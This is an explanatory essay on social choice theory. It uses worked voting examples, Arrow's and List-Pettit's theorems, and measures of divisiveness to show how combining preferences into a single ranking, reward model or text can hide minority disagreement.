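# Keeping minority disagreement visible when many preferences are combined into one shared reference

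## What a shared reference is and how it can hide disagreement

Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn their members' opinions into collective decisions. It goes back to the eighteenth century, when the Frenchmen Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda defended rival ways of counting votes among several candidates. It took its modern form in the 1950s, when the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked what any method of combining preferences could achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the field as a cluster of models and results rather than a single theory.

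Most of that work concerns which result a group should reach. A separate question is how much people can learn from the result alone about the opinions that went into it. After a committee ranks ten applicants, few of the people who use the ranking go back to the ballots. "Shared reference" is not an established term. Here it means the one ranking, scoring model or text that a group or system consults instead of its members' separate opinions. A shared reference may or may not show that some members disagreed with the outcome.

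### Profiles, rules and results

A profile lists every member's preferences separately. An aggregation rule turns any profile into a collective result, often a complete ranking. Such a ranking compares every pair of options, allows ties and contains no cycles.

Combining many people's rankings into one unavoidably loses information, so it matters which differences are lost. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways without ties, and 100 people can be distributed over those orderings in more than 10²⁴ ways, even ignoring who holds which. But there are only 75 complete rankings of four options if ties are allowed, so any rule that returns one must give the same result for enormous numbers of different distributions.

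The most familiar kind of shared reference is a ranking, such as a shortlist of candidates or a priority list of projects. Another kind is a scoring model, which gives each option a number, often including options that nobody has compared. AI developers fit one of these, called a reward model, to people's choices between pairs of responses. A shared reference can also be an agreed text, such as a committee report, a party programme or the written "constitution" of principles that some developers use to steer a language model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a constitution is itself the product of aggregating preferences over principles. A ranking can hide disagreement because it omits the size of the majorities behind it. A score adds up support from different people, so 200 points from 100 people may mean that all of them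 put an option second, or that half put it first and half third. In a text, a sentence that 60 people wanted and 40 opposed looks the same as one that all 100 wanted.

### Sixty against forty

Suppose 100 people rank four options. Sixty rank A over B over C over D, and the other forty rank C over B over A over D.

Majority voting compares the options two at a time. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, B beats C by 60 to 40, and all three beat D by 100 to 0, so the collective order is A, B, C, D. Borda's method gives each option 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and none for a last. A gets 60 × 3 + 40 × 1 = 220 points, B gets 200, C gets 180 and D gets 0, which gives the same order.

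If 100 people all ranked A over B over C over D, both rules would produce that same order. Someone who has only the final ranking cannot tell whether everyone agreed or the group split 60 to 40, with forty people putting C first.

The two rules agree here, so the example does not depend on which one is used. In other cases, the choice of rule changes the ranking. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules produce different orders. Borda ranks the options C, B, A. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, ranks them A, B, C. Ranked pairs, which discards the narrowest majority when majorities conflict, ranks them B, C, A. Each ranking is complete, but it also hides the fact that another defensible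 rule would have ordered the options differently.

Publishing the numbers behind the order helps only partly. Borda totals of 220, 200, 180 and 0 rule out unanimity, which would have given 300, 200, 100 and 0, but they don't establish that the group consists of two blocs. The right-hand column below shows a third profile, in which the same amount of pairwise disagreement is spread across six orderings.

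| | Unanimous | Two blocs | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People holding each ranking (D always last) | 100 ABC | 60 ABC, 40 CBA | 40 ABC, 20 CBA, 10 each of ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB |
| Majority order | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| Borda points | 300, 200, 100, 0 | 220, 200, 180, 0 | 220, 200, 180, 0 |
| Majority for A over B, A over C, B over C | 100 each | 60 each | 60 each |
| Agreement index | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
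| Divisiveness of A | 0 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Divisiveness of B | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |

The agreement index in the table is the average margin of the pairwise votes, as a share of the group, so it runs from 0 for a perfect split on every pair to 1 for unanimity. It cannot separate the two divided groups because it uses only pairwise shares. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) shows that some standard measures of disagreement require the share of people who rank each option first in every set of three. It also shows that, for any subset size, there are two preference profiles that match on all first-place shares up to that size but differ at the next.

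Divisiveness is one of the measures that need the extra information. *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation* (Colley, Grandi and colleagues, 2023) computes it for an option A by comparing A with each rival in turn. For each rival, people are split by which of the two they prefer, and the gap between A's average Borda scores in the two groups is measured. A's divisiveness is the average of those gaps. In the two-bloc profile, A and C both score 0.44 and B scores 0, which is right because everybody ranks B second and the disagreement is about A and C.

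Their measure also has a parameter that sets how much the size of a dissenting group counts. In one of their examples, nine people out of ten rank an option first and one ranks it last. When the parameter is zero, that option gets the maximum divisiveness score of 1. When size counts fully, its score drops to 0.36, below the scores of options that divide the ten people evenly but less sharply. Choosing the parameter means judging whether a lone dissenter should count as much as half the group, which no formula can settle.

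A collective ranking may give no hint of where people disagree. Contested options, for instance, may not end up in the middle. *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data* (Navarrete and colleagues, 2022) reports on an online experiment in which people assembled their own government programmes from the proposals of candidates in the French and Brazilian presidential elections. The divisiveness of a proposal was uncorrelated with its standing under the traditional aggregation functions. The participants were volunteers on a website, not a sample of either electorate, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic above.

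### Being visible, having influence, deciding

A minority may object to a collective result for different reasons, and addressing one objection can leave the others unresolved. The forty people may want their disagreement to be visible, they may want their preferences to have some influence on the outcome, or they may want to decide the outcome in certain cases, whatever the others think.

Dissent is visible when a reader can tell from the shared reference that disagreement exists, how large it is and what it concerns. The reference does not have to name the dissenters. Suppose the group publishes the order A, B, C, D and adds a dissent rate for each comparison, which is the share of members who hold the opposite preference. The rate is 40 percent for A over B, A over C and B over C, and zero for the comparisons with D. Readers can now see the dissent, but the order is the same one that majority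 voting would have produced without the rates.

A minority can also change which option comes first without its disagreement being visible in the result. If the forty instead rank B over C over A over D, and the sixty keep their ranking, majority voting still returns A, B, C, D. Borda counting now gives B 240 points, A 220, C 140 and D 0, so B wins, although sixty people prefer A. But 100 people who all ranked the options B, A, C, D would have produced the same published order, so it doesn't show that people disagreed or that a majority ranked A first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Borda's method as favouring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement, and both happen here.

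Deciding is a stronger demand. The economist Amartya Sen argued that each person should have a personal sphere in which their preference settles the collective one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of which side someone sleeps on. A group can have such a right too. If B and C in the original profile differ only in a matter that concerns the forty, and the rule therefore lets the forty settle that comparison, C goes above B. Majorities settle the rest, and the result is A, C, B, D. The forty have decided one comparison outright, but the ranking again looks like that of a group that agrees.

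The Pareto dominance rule gives every member a veto, because it ranks one option above another only if every member prefers it. In the example, this puts A, B and C above D and leaves A, B and C unordered among themselves. The missing rankings show that members disagree and which options they disagree about. They don't show how many members disagree, since one objector would have left the same options unordered as forty did. The forty can prevent A from being ranked above C, but they can't get C ranked above A.

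### A tidy result is not a transparent one

Much of the classical worry about majority voting is that its results can be incoherent. With three or more options, majorities can form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The 60 to 40 example has no cycle, yet its output still hides the disagreement of forty people. Removing cycles therefore doesn't make disagreement visible, and can even help hide it. A group whose members all hold the same ordering cannot produce a majority cycle, so a cycle shows that members disagree. A procedure that breaks the cycle and prints a clean ranking removes that evidence.

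### Error or difference in values

How much should it matter that the forty have vanished? That depends on what their disagreement is.

On one reading, people are estimating a common truth, and some get it wrong. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each person is more likely than not to judge a yes-or-no question correctly, and people judge independently, then the majority is more reliable than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Suppose A and C are rival answers to a factual question, equally likely at the outset, and each of the 100 people has a 60 percent chance of picking the right one. A 60 to 40 vote for A then puts the odds in its favour at (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, where the exponent is the majority's margin of 20 votes. Under these assumptions, dropping the forty from the record does little harm.

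These conditions are hard to meet, though. Suppose the 100 people form five groups of twenty, and everyone in each group votes the way its one independent thinker does. If three groups choose A and two don't, the tally is still 60 to 40, but the odds for A are now only 1.5 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a crowd copying a few opinion leaders is no more reliable than a few independent people, and it cites Franz Dietrich's argument that one can never have evidence for both of Condorcet's assumptions at once. So even someone who regards all dissent as error has a reason to record its size and pattern, to help judge how far to trust the answer.

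On the other reading, the forty want something different and have made no mistake. If A and C are policies, forty people will live under one they ranked third, and counting more votes cannot show that their ranking was wrong. Their number now measures how many people bear that result rather than how confident we should be in it, and it leaves out how much each of them bears. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, whose result the same encyclopedia entry reports, show that total utility is greatest when each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. By that standard, forty people outweigh sixty if each of the forty has more than one and a half times as much at stake as each of the sixty, which neither a ranking nor a head count reveals.

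With two options and equal stakes, the choice of reading makes little difference to which rule to use. Majority voting is then the most reliable estimator under Condorcet's assumptions. Kenneth May proved that it is also the only rule that treats voters equally, treats options equally and responds positively to every change of vote. With more options, or with a shared reference that people consult repeatedly, the readings can call for different rules. Someone looking for the truth wants the most probable answer every time, while someone dividing benefits among people with different values may want the forty to get their way in some share of cases, or may want several answers side by side. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that it may be unfair for an AI system to always give the same reply to a controversial question.

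This is why we have to decide whether to treat disagreement as error or as real difference before choosing a rule for combining preferences. A method that is excellent at averaging away error can, for that reason, be bad at representing people who differ. In practice, people often choose the method first and adopt its interpretation of disagreement without noticing. Halpern and colleagues observe that the usual ways of training language models on human feedback treat the people who give it as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around one truth. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, say in effect that such disagreements are often substantive.

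Most real groups surely contain both kinds of people, and the ballots don't show who is which. A person who ranks C first because she has misjudged its cost marks her ballot the same way as someone who knows the cost and would gladly pay it.

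## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Majority voting and Borda's method both hid the forty dissenters' disagreement, and another method might do better. Around 1950, Kenneth Arrow listed conditions that a reasonable aggregation rule should meet and proved that no rule meets all of them. Writers on democracy and, more recently, on AI have drawn sweeping conclusions from this. Some of those conclusions don't follow, and we can tell which by examining the conditions and how they conflict.

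### A majority cycle from three equal groups

Suppose 99 people rank three options. Thirty-three rank A over B over C, 33 rank B over C over A, and 33 rank C over A over B. Everyone whose favourite is A or C prefers A to B, so A beats B by 66 to 33. Everyone whose favourite is A or B prefers B to C, so B beats C by the same margin. Everyone whose favourite is B or C prefers C to A, so C beats A by the same margin. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. There is no Condorcet winner, because every option loses to another by two to one.

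Any strict ranking the group now publishes overrides a two-thirds majority on at least one pair of options. The order A, B, C goes against the 66 people who prefer C to A, and nothing in the votes favours it over B, C, A or C, A, B. If the group votes in stages, the order of the votes determines the winner. C wins if A and B meet first, A wins if B and C meet first, and B wins if A and C meet first. A three-way tie would treat the options equally, but a reader could not tell it apart from the result if all 99 people were indifferent.

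With three voters, three options and no ties, 12 of the 216 possible profiles (about 6 percent) produce a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the share grows with the number of voters and options if all profiles are equally likely, but that even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer.

### Arrow's five conditions

Arrow asked whether some rule other than majority voting avoids the problem. The notation x Rᵢ y means that person i likes x at least as much as y, and x Pᵢ y means that person i strictly prefers x to y. R and P without a subscript stand for the collective comparison. An aggregation rule F turns each profile ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ into a collective relation R.

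| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule accepts every possible combination of rankings | F gives a result for every ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ in which each Rᵢ is complete and transitive |
| Ordering | The result is always a complete ranking | For all x, y, z: x R y or y R x; and if x R y and y R z, then x R z |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group | If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y |
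| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective comparison of two options depends only on how members compare those two | If Rᵢ and Rᵢ* agree on x and y for every i, then R and R* agree on x and y |
| Non-dictatorship | No single person's strict preferences always become the group's | There is no i such that, for all x, y and every profile, x Pᵢ y implies x P y |

Arrow's theorem is that, with a finite group of at least two people and at least three options, no rule satisfies all five.

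Each condition looks mild on its own, but universal domain requires a rule to meet the others at every possible profile of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) notes that three people and three options allow 13³ = 2,197 profiles when ties count, and independence links the results at different profiles. Majority voting meets every condition except ordering, which fails for the three equal groups. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) proves the theorem in this form, showing that a rule that compares every pair and meets the other conditions must produce a cycle at some profile.

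Arrow's theorem does not depend on the rankings being preferences. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) derives it as one instance of a general result about combining graphs, which are sets of points joined by arrows. The same difficulty can therefore arise when a group combines rankings of hypotheses by plausibility, or when one person combines rankings based on several criteria.

### The proof through decisive groups

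A group of people is decisive if, whenever all of them strictly prefer x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y no matter what everyone else thinks. The proof first shows that a group that can decide one pair of options this way can decide every pair. It then shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.

The spreading step starts with a group G that can get A above B even when everyone outside it prefers B to A. Suppose everyone in G ranks A over B over C, and everyone outside puts B above both A and C, in either order. G's power puts A above B. Everyone prefers B to C, so weak Pareto puts B above C, and transitivity then puts A above C. Under independence, only people's rankings of A against C can affect this result, so G can put A above C however the outsiders rank those two. A similar argument shows that G can put C above B. Suppose everyone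 in G ranks C over A over B, and everyone outside puts both B and C above A, in either order. Everyone prefers C to A, and G's power puts A above B, so C goes above B however the outsiders rank those two. Repeating these two arguments extends G's power to every pair.

This limits what a group can grant a minority. In the example, 60 people rank A over B over C over D, and 40 rank C over B over A over D. The group might let the 40 decide between B and C because that choice concerns only them. Under Arrow's conditions, the 40 would then decide every other comparison too. To limit their right to that one pair, the group needs a rule that breaks one of the conditions.

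The shrinking step starts with the group of all voters, which is decisive by weak Pareto. Any decisive group with at least two members can be split into two smaller groups, G₁ and G₂. Suppose the ballots follow Condorcet's pattern, so that G₁ ranks A over B over C, G₂ ranks B over C over A, and anyone else ranks C over A over B. G₁ and G₂ both prefer B to C, and together they are decisive, so B goes above C. If A also goes above C, only G₁ wanted that, so by the spreading step G₁ is decisive over every pair. If A does not go above C, completeness puts C at least level with A. B is above C, so B is also above A. Only G₂ wanted that, so G₂ is decisive. Either way, a smaller group is decisive, and the argument repeats until that group is one person, who is a dictator.

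### What relaxing a condition buys

Giving up weak Pareto gains little, since it admits a rule that produces the same ranking whatever people prefer and another that always reverses a particular person's ranking. A better reason to be wary of unanimity is that it can hide disagreement about the facts. Two men may both prefer fighting a duel to not fighting because each overestimates his chances of winning. A record of their preferences alone would not reveal that they disagree about who is likely to win.

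A group can also restrict the domain by designing its rule only for certain profiles. For example, majority voting never cycles when an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences, meaning that the options lie on a line and each person likes them less the further they are from a favourite. Amartya Sen found a weaker condition that also suffices for a transitive result. Every set of three options must contain one that nobody ranks in some particular place, whether first, middle or last. The 60 to 40 profile meets this condition because nobody ranks B last among A, B and C. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't prevent a coherent majority ranking there, but that ranking still hides the forty's disagreement. The burden of restricting the domain falls on people with unusual rankings, because the guarantee holds only if no ballot takes the profile outside the domain. Sometimes the restriction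 is harmless because nobody holds the excluded preferences, as when selfish people divide a pie and none of them wants a smaller slice.

Borda's method violates independence. In the 60 to 40 example, B overtakes A once the forty move B above C, even though nobody has changed how they rank A against B. The forty gain influence because the method treats C's position as evidence of how strongly they prefer B to A, which independence does not allow.

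The ban isn't obviously a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds surprisingly little in the literature to justify it, and reports Gerry Mackie's objection that the word "irrelevant" is misleading. In the 2000 American presidential election, for example, independence would require the collective comparison of Bush and Gore to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the same ballot.

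In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, Gibbard (2014) traces the impossibility chiefly to independence combined with what he calls fixity. Fixity means that the same collective preference relation determines the choice from every set of options. A group that consults a shared ranking has accepted fixity. It could instead hold a new vote for each set of options, but then it would have no single ranking to consult.

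Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to collect more than rankings. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, and his framework uses only rankings. Sen showed that collecting scores doesn't help unless they are comparable between people. Under independence, a rule comparing two options can use only each person's scores for those two. If each person's scale can be stretched and shifted freely, those scores show only which option the person prefers. Suppose each of the sixty scores A one point above C, and each of the forty scores C two points above A. C then wins by 80 points to 60. Halve the forty's scale and A wins by 60 to 40, though nobody's preferences have changed. With a defensible common scale, a minority can outweigh a majority that cares less, but the total still hides the losing side as thoroughly as a vote count does.

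### Dropping completeness

Ordering is the most interesting condition for visible dissent, especially its requirement that the ranking be complete. A complete ranking must include a verdict on every pair of options, even those people disagree about. A partial ranking could record what the group accepts and leave the rest open. This seems to offer a way around Arrow's theorem, since the second step of its proof fails if A and C can stay unranked.

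Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, worked out how much freedom the change gives. He kept universal domain, weak Pareto, independence and transitivity, and dropped only completeness. Every rule that meets these conditions has exactly one ruling group, which he calls an oligarchy, and its membership does not vary with the ballots. Two things are true of an oligarchy G:

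- If x Pᵢ y for every i in G, then x P y. The members prevail whenever they all agree.
- If x Pᵢ y for at least one i in G, then y R x is false. Each member can stop y from going above x or level with it.

When two members hold opposite strict preferences, therefore, the pair stays unranked.

The veto follows from the spreading step, which doesn't need completeness. Everyone together is decisive and the number of people is finite, so there is a smallest decisive group, G. Suppose Ann belongs to G and prefers x to y, but the rule puts y at least level with x. By independence, the position of a third option w cannot affect how the rule ranks x against y. Let Ann rank x over w over y, let the other members of G put w below both x and y, and let everyone outside G put w above both. All of G prefers x to w, so the rule puts x above w. Since y is at least level with x, y is also above w. But only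 the members of G other than Ann prefer y to w. They have prevailed against everyone else, so by the spreading step they are a decisive group. This contradicts the assumption that G is the smallest.

The theorem leaves the size of the oligarchy open, and the size makes a large difference to what the forty get:

| Ruling group | Result for the 60 to 40 profile |
|---|---|
| One of the sixty (a dictator) | A, B, C, D |
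| Seven of the sixty | A, B, C, D |
| One of the sixty and one of the forty | A, B and C above D, otherwise unranked |
| All 100 people | A, B and C above D, otherwise unranked |

A rule that permits gaps in the collective ranking does not necessarily make dissent visible. If seven of the sixty rule, the output is a complete ranking, and a gap in some other result would be evidence that the seven disagreed, never that the forty objected. Weymark describes a trade-off between spreading authority over many people and having a collective ranking that covers many pairs.

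Most groups would want to treat their members alike, so that exchanging two people's ballots changes nothing. Under such a rule, the oligarchy must be the whole membership, so everyone has a veto. Weymark also strengthens the Pareto condition slightly, so that x ranks above y if someone strictly prefers x and nobody strictly prefers y. The only rule that then remains ranks x at least as high as y exactly when every person likes x at least as much as y. If no ballot contains ties, this is the Pareto dominance rule.

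Even requiring 99 votes out of 100 is not enough. Suppose any 99 people could prevail over the one left out. Then everyone but Ann is decisive, and so is everyone but Bob. Let Ann rank y over z over x, let Bob rank z over x over y, and let the other 98 rank x over y over z. Everyone but Ann puts x above y, and everyone but Bob puts y above z, so transitivity puts x above z. Only the 98 prefer x to z, so they are decisive as well. Repeating the argument removes a third person, then a fourth, until x ranks above z although all 100 people prefer z, which violates weak Pareto. Any threshold short of unanimity must therefore break one of the conditions. For example, a two-thirds rule produces the full cycle when applied to Condorcet's three equal groups.

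In the 60 to 40 example, the rule keeps three of the six comparisons, which together establish only that D is last. If one person among the hundred put D first, the rule would rank nothing. Larger groups are less likely to be unanimous. If each person independently has a 99 percent chance of preferring x to y, a group of 100 unanimously prefers x about 37 percent of the time, and a group of 1,000 does so about once in 23,000 tries.

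In his original paper, *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow pointed out that replacing an excise tax with a suitable redistribution could benefit everybody, but that many different redistributions would do so. People's unanimous wish for improvement is therefore "no prescription for action" until society has some way of choosing among those redistributions. He added that a society that only makes changes that injure nobody has sanctified the status quo.

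How much a veto helps the forty depends on that status quo, even though the partial ranking is the same either way. If A is in force and stays in force until the group agrees on something else, an unranked pair leaves the forty with A. If C is in force, the unranked pair gives them everything they wanted.

### Ties and gaps

A group could keep completeness and relax transitivity instead. *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard, 2014; written in 1969) examines rules in which strict collective preference is transitive but ties need not be. Again, every permitted rule is an oligarchy. Gibbard called it a "liberum veto" oligarchy, after the right of a single deputy in the old Polish parliament to block legislation. When oligarchs disagree about two options, Gibbard's rules declare a tie, whereas Weymark's leave the options unranked.

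The difference between the two kinds of oligarchy hardly matters if the group only needs a shortlist. When no ballot contains ties and the same people rule, both kinds leave the same options unbeaten. In the running example, with everyone in the oligarchy, A, B and C all survive. But the two outputs lead readers to different conclusions. Suppose sixty people rank A over C over B and forty rank B over A over C. They disagree about how B compares with A and C, but all 100 prefer A to C. Under Gibbard's version, A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. Someone who takes a tie to mean equal value will find this incoherent. A partial ranking avoids the problem by putting A above C and leaving B unranked relative to both.

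Maynard-Reid and Lehmann, in *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs*, make a more general objection to ties. A household that is indifferent between two films might as well take a passer-by's recommendation, but if it has been arguing over the films, one more opinion should carry much less weight. In their view, requiring a collective relation to be complete amounts to assuming that such conflicts don't exist. They propose a format, developed for beliefs, that can record both "there is reason to put x above y" and "there is reason to put y above x". Recording both means there is conflict, and recording neither means there is indifference.

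This makes conflict explicit, but their format also has a drawback. Conflict spreads because they require the entries to be transitive. In the example with the unplaced B, A conflicts with B and B conflicts with C, so the format also records a conflict between A and C, even though all 100 people agree about those two. Maynard-Reid and Lehmann acknowledge this effect and defend it because they want to capture conflicts implied by a chain of inconsistent opinions as well as direct ones.

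People's own rankings may be incomplete too, as when someone cannot compare two candidates. *Aggregating partially ordered preferences* shows that, under certain conditions, an Arrow-type impossibility still holds for incomplete rankings, and that it can hold even if the group only needs to identify its most preferred options.

### Strategic ballots and protected choices

Arrow's theorem takes the ballots as given. In the 1970s Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related result about whether voters have reason to fill them in honestly. If a rule picks one winner for every possible set of rankings, at least three options can win, and the rule is not a dictatorship, then in some cases a voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

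In the running example, suppose twenty of the forty really rank B over C over A over D, and the other twenty keep the ranking C over B over A over D. Under Borda's method, A and B now tie at 220. Any one of the twenty who favour C can break the tie in favour of B, which that voter prefers to A, by pretending to rank B first. When critics raised this weakness, Borda is said to have replied indignantly that his scheme was for honest people.

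Misreporting can win a minority a better outcome, but its ballots then no longer record what it wants. If all forty favour C and all forty pretend to favour B, B wins and the published totals show C with 140 points instead of 180. The majority can misreport too, at some risk. If the sixty expect the forty to misreport and rank A, C, D, B to push B down, but the forty vote honestly, C wins with 240 points to A's 220. If people voted this way, a tally meant to show disagreement would mostly show their guesses about how others would vote.

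Sen's liberal paradox concerns a different protection, the right to have the final say within one's own sphere. He proved that if a rule accepts every combination of individual rankings, respects unanimous preferences and gives at least two people the final say over one pair of options each, it will sometimes produce a cycle. In his best-known example, there is one copy of a racy novel, which a prude, a libertine or nobody will read. The prude would most like nobody to read it, then to read it himself, and least wants the libertine to read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, then to read it himself, and least wants it to go unread. The prude has the right to choose between reading it himself and nobody reading it, so "nobody" ranks above "prude". The libertine has the same right over his own reading, so "libertine" ranks above "nobody". Both prefer "prude" to "libertine",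 which completes the cycle.

Protecting a minority's right to decide certain matters for itself can conflict with a preference that everyone, including the minority, shares. The group then has to override either the right or the shared preference. Neither choice determines whether readers will be able to see that the two conflicted.

### What Arrow's theorem proves about a single reward model

The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that there is no coherent popular will for a democracy to carry out. Gârbacea (2026) reads the theorem similarly in the debate over AI reward models, citing Arrow in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* to support the claim that combining diverse preferences into one reward signal without imposing value choices is theoretically impossible.

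Gârbacea concedes that Arrow's formal conditions "do not transfer directly" to training, because the theorem is about rankings of separate options while training fits a continuous function by probabilistic methods. Gârbacea instead offers the theorem as a conceptual motivation for the view that no way of combining differing preferences is neutral between values. That view seems right, and the choice between majority voting and Borda's method already illustrates it. But Gârbacea also writes of "the impossibility of principled preference aggregation", which is a much stronger claim. A rule can be principled and still fail independence, as Borda's method does, and its defenders think independence is the wrong principle.

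Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the paper's main example, in which sixty percent of annotators prefer direct answers, forty percent prefer answers with careful caveats, and a model trained on the average learns to be direct. The theorem requires at least three options, and with only two, majority voting meets all of its conditions. The forty percent have a real complaint, because they lose every time and their preference doesn't show in the result, but no impossibility theorem makes this unavoidable.

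A reward model gives every response a number, so its output is always a complete ranking. If a developer derives that ranking from people's rankings alone, Arrow's theorem implies that the procedure must fail one of the other four conditions at some profile. The theorem doesn't show how often such a profile occurs, and it may never come up. The developer can still build the model, but it is useful to ask which condition the procedure violates and who bears the consequences.

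Personalised models avoid aggregation wherever each user can have a separate answer. But Gârbacea's proposal keeps safety constraints that apply to every user. People disagree about what those constraints should be, so somebody has to combine their views or impose a decision, and the problems of aggregation return.

Arrow's theorem does not show that a group must discard its dissent to reach a result. The theorem's conditions apply to the ranking and don't limit what the group publishes with it. Even if one voter dictated the ranking, the group could still publish every ballot alongside it.

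A group can go further and publish something other than a ranking. *Sophisticated Preference Aggregation* (Sanver and Selçuk, 2007) studies rules whose output is a weighted comparison of each pair. The rules that respect unanimity and treat pairs independently form a large class, ranging from dictatorship to rules that treat everyone alike. One such output is a plain table of the votes on each pair, from which readers can work out every dissent rate. Each entry depends only on how people compare that pair, and every ballot counts equally. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the table because it isn't an ordering, but for the same reason it can leave a decision-maker without a clear choice. For Condorcet's three equal groups, the table would show a 66 to 33 split on all three pairs, with no order to follow.

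## When a group must agree on reasons as well as outcomes

A cycle in a table of pairwise votes is acceptable because nobody takes the table for one coherent opinion. Many groups, however, need a coherent position. A court's findings have to support its verdict, and a party's promises have to be consistent with each other. The shared reference is then a set of linked statements, and accepting some of them commits the group to others.

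### Three judges and a contract

The standard example comes from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, and *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses it to introduce a general problem. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant breached it (q).

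| | p: valid contract | q: breach | p and q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Allen | yes | no | no |
| Judge Baker | no | yes | no |
| Judge Clark | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority view is that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. Two judges accept that there was a valid contract and two accept that it was breached, but only Clark accepts both. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

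Majorities can even accept every reason for a decision that all members of the group oppose. In another of their examples, the employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety guard. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise, although a two-to-one majority accepts each point.

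List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, explains that majority voting can produce this inconsistency only when there are at least three statements that cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection of them could be. In the contract case, these are "valid contract", "breach" and "not liable". Two statements that contradict each other cannot both win a majority, because at least one person would have to accept both. Condorcet's cycle is a special case in which the statements have the form "A is preferable to B".

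### The List-Pettit theorem

List and Pettit proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of at least two people who judge at least the statements p, q, "p and q" and "not (p and q)". It requires each person's set of judgements, and the group's, to be complete, consistent and deductively closed. A set is complete if it contains each statement or its negation, consistent if it never contains both, and deductively closed if it contains every statement under consideration that follows from the others in it.

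The theorem is that no rule can always produce such a set for the group while meeting three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of complete, consistent and deductively closed individual sets.
- Anonymity: exchanging two people's judgements leaves the result unchanged.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

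The proof uses anonymity and systematicity, which together require a group to accept all or none of the statements that have the same number of supporters. In the contract case, p, q and "not (p and q)" have two supporters each, so the court must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the court accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", because it has not accepted the negation. But "p and q" implies p, which the court did not accept.

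The same problem arises in every odd-numbered group of three or more, because adding one judge who accepts both p and q and another who rejects both gives each of the three statements one more supporter. In an even-numbered group, half the members can accept "p and q" while the other half reject it. The group must then accept both "p and q" and its negation, or neither.

Like Arrow's theorem, this theorem doesn't show how often troublesome profiles occur. List and Pettit regard systematicity as the most contestable condition, and a court has reason to drop it because findings and verdicts serve different purposes.

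### Whose disagreement each way out removes

One way to drop systematicity is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. The court then finds a valid contract and a breach, and holds the defendant liable. Its reasons support its verdict, but two of the three judges reject that verdict. Under the same procedure, the employees would give up a pay rise that all of them want to keep. Someone who reads only the group's final statements would see a well-supported decision and no sign of this opposition.

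Premise voting also needs agreement on which statements are the premises. If the court votes on the contract and on liability, it finds a valid contract and no liability, so it must conclude that there was no breach, although Baker and Clark think there was one. If it votes on breach and liability instead, it must conclude that there was no valid contract, although Allen and Clark think there was. The person who sets the order of votes therefore chooses which majority to overrule. List calls this path dependence and notes that some people see it as a virtue because certain statements deserve priority.

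Judges can also manipulate a vote on premises. Allen thinks the contract was valid but doesn't want the defendant held liable. By voting that the contract was invalid, Allen can change the majority's decision on that premise and prevent a finding of liability.

Alternatively, the court can vote on the conclusion alone, finding the defendant not liable by two to one and adopting no reasons. This overrules only Clark, but the ruling does not show that Allen and Baker reached the same answer on opposite grounds. *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) relates this method to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement". Such an agreement is useful when people can agree on what to do but would never agree on why. It is less useful to the losing side, who cannot tell what would have won the case, and to a later court hearing a case with similar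 facts.

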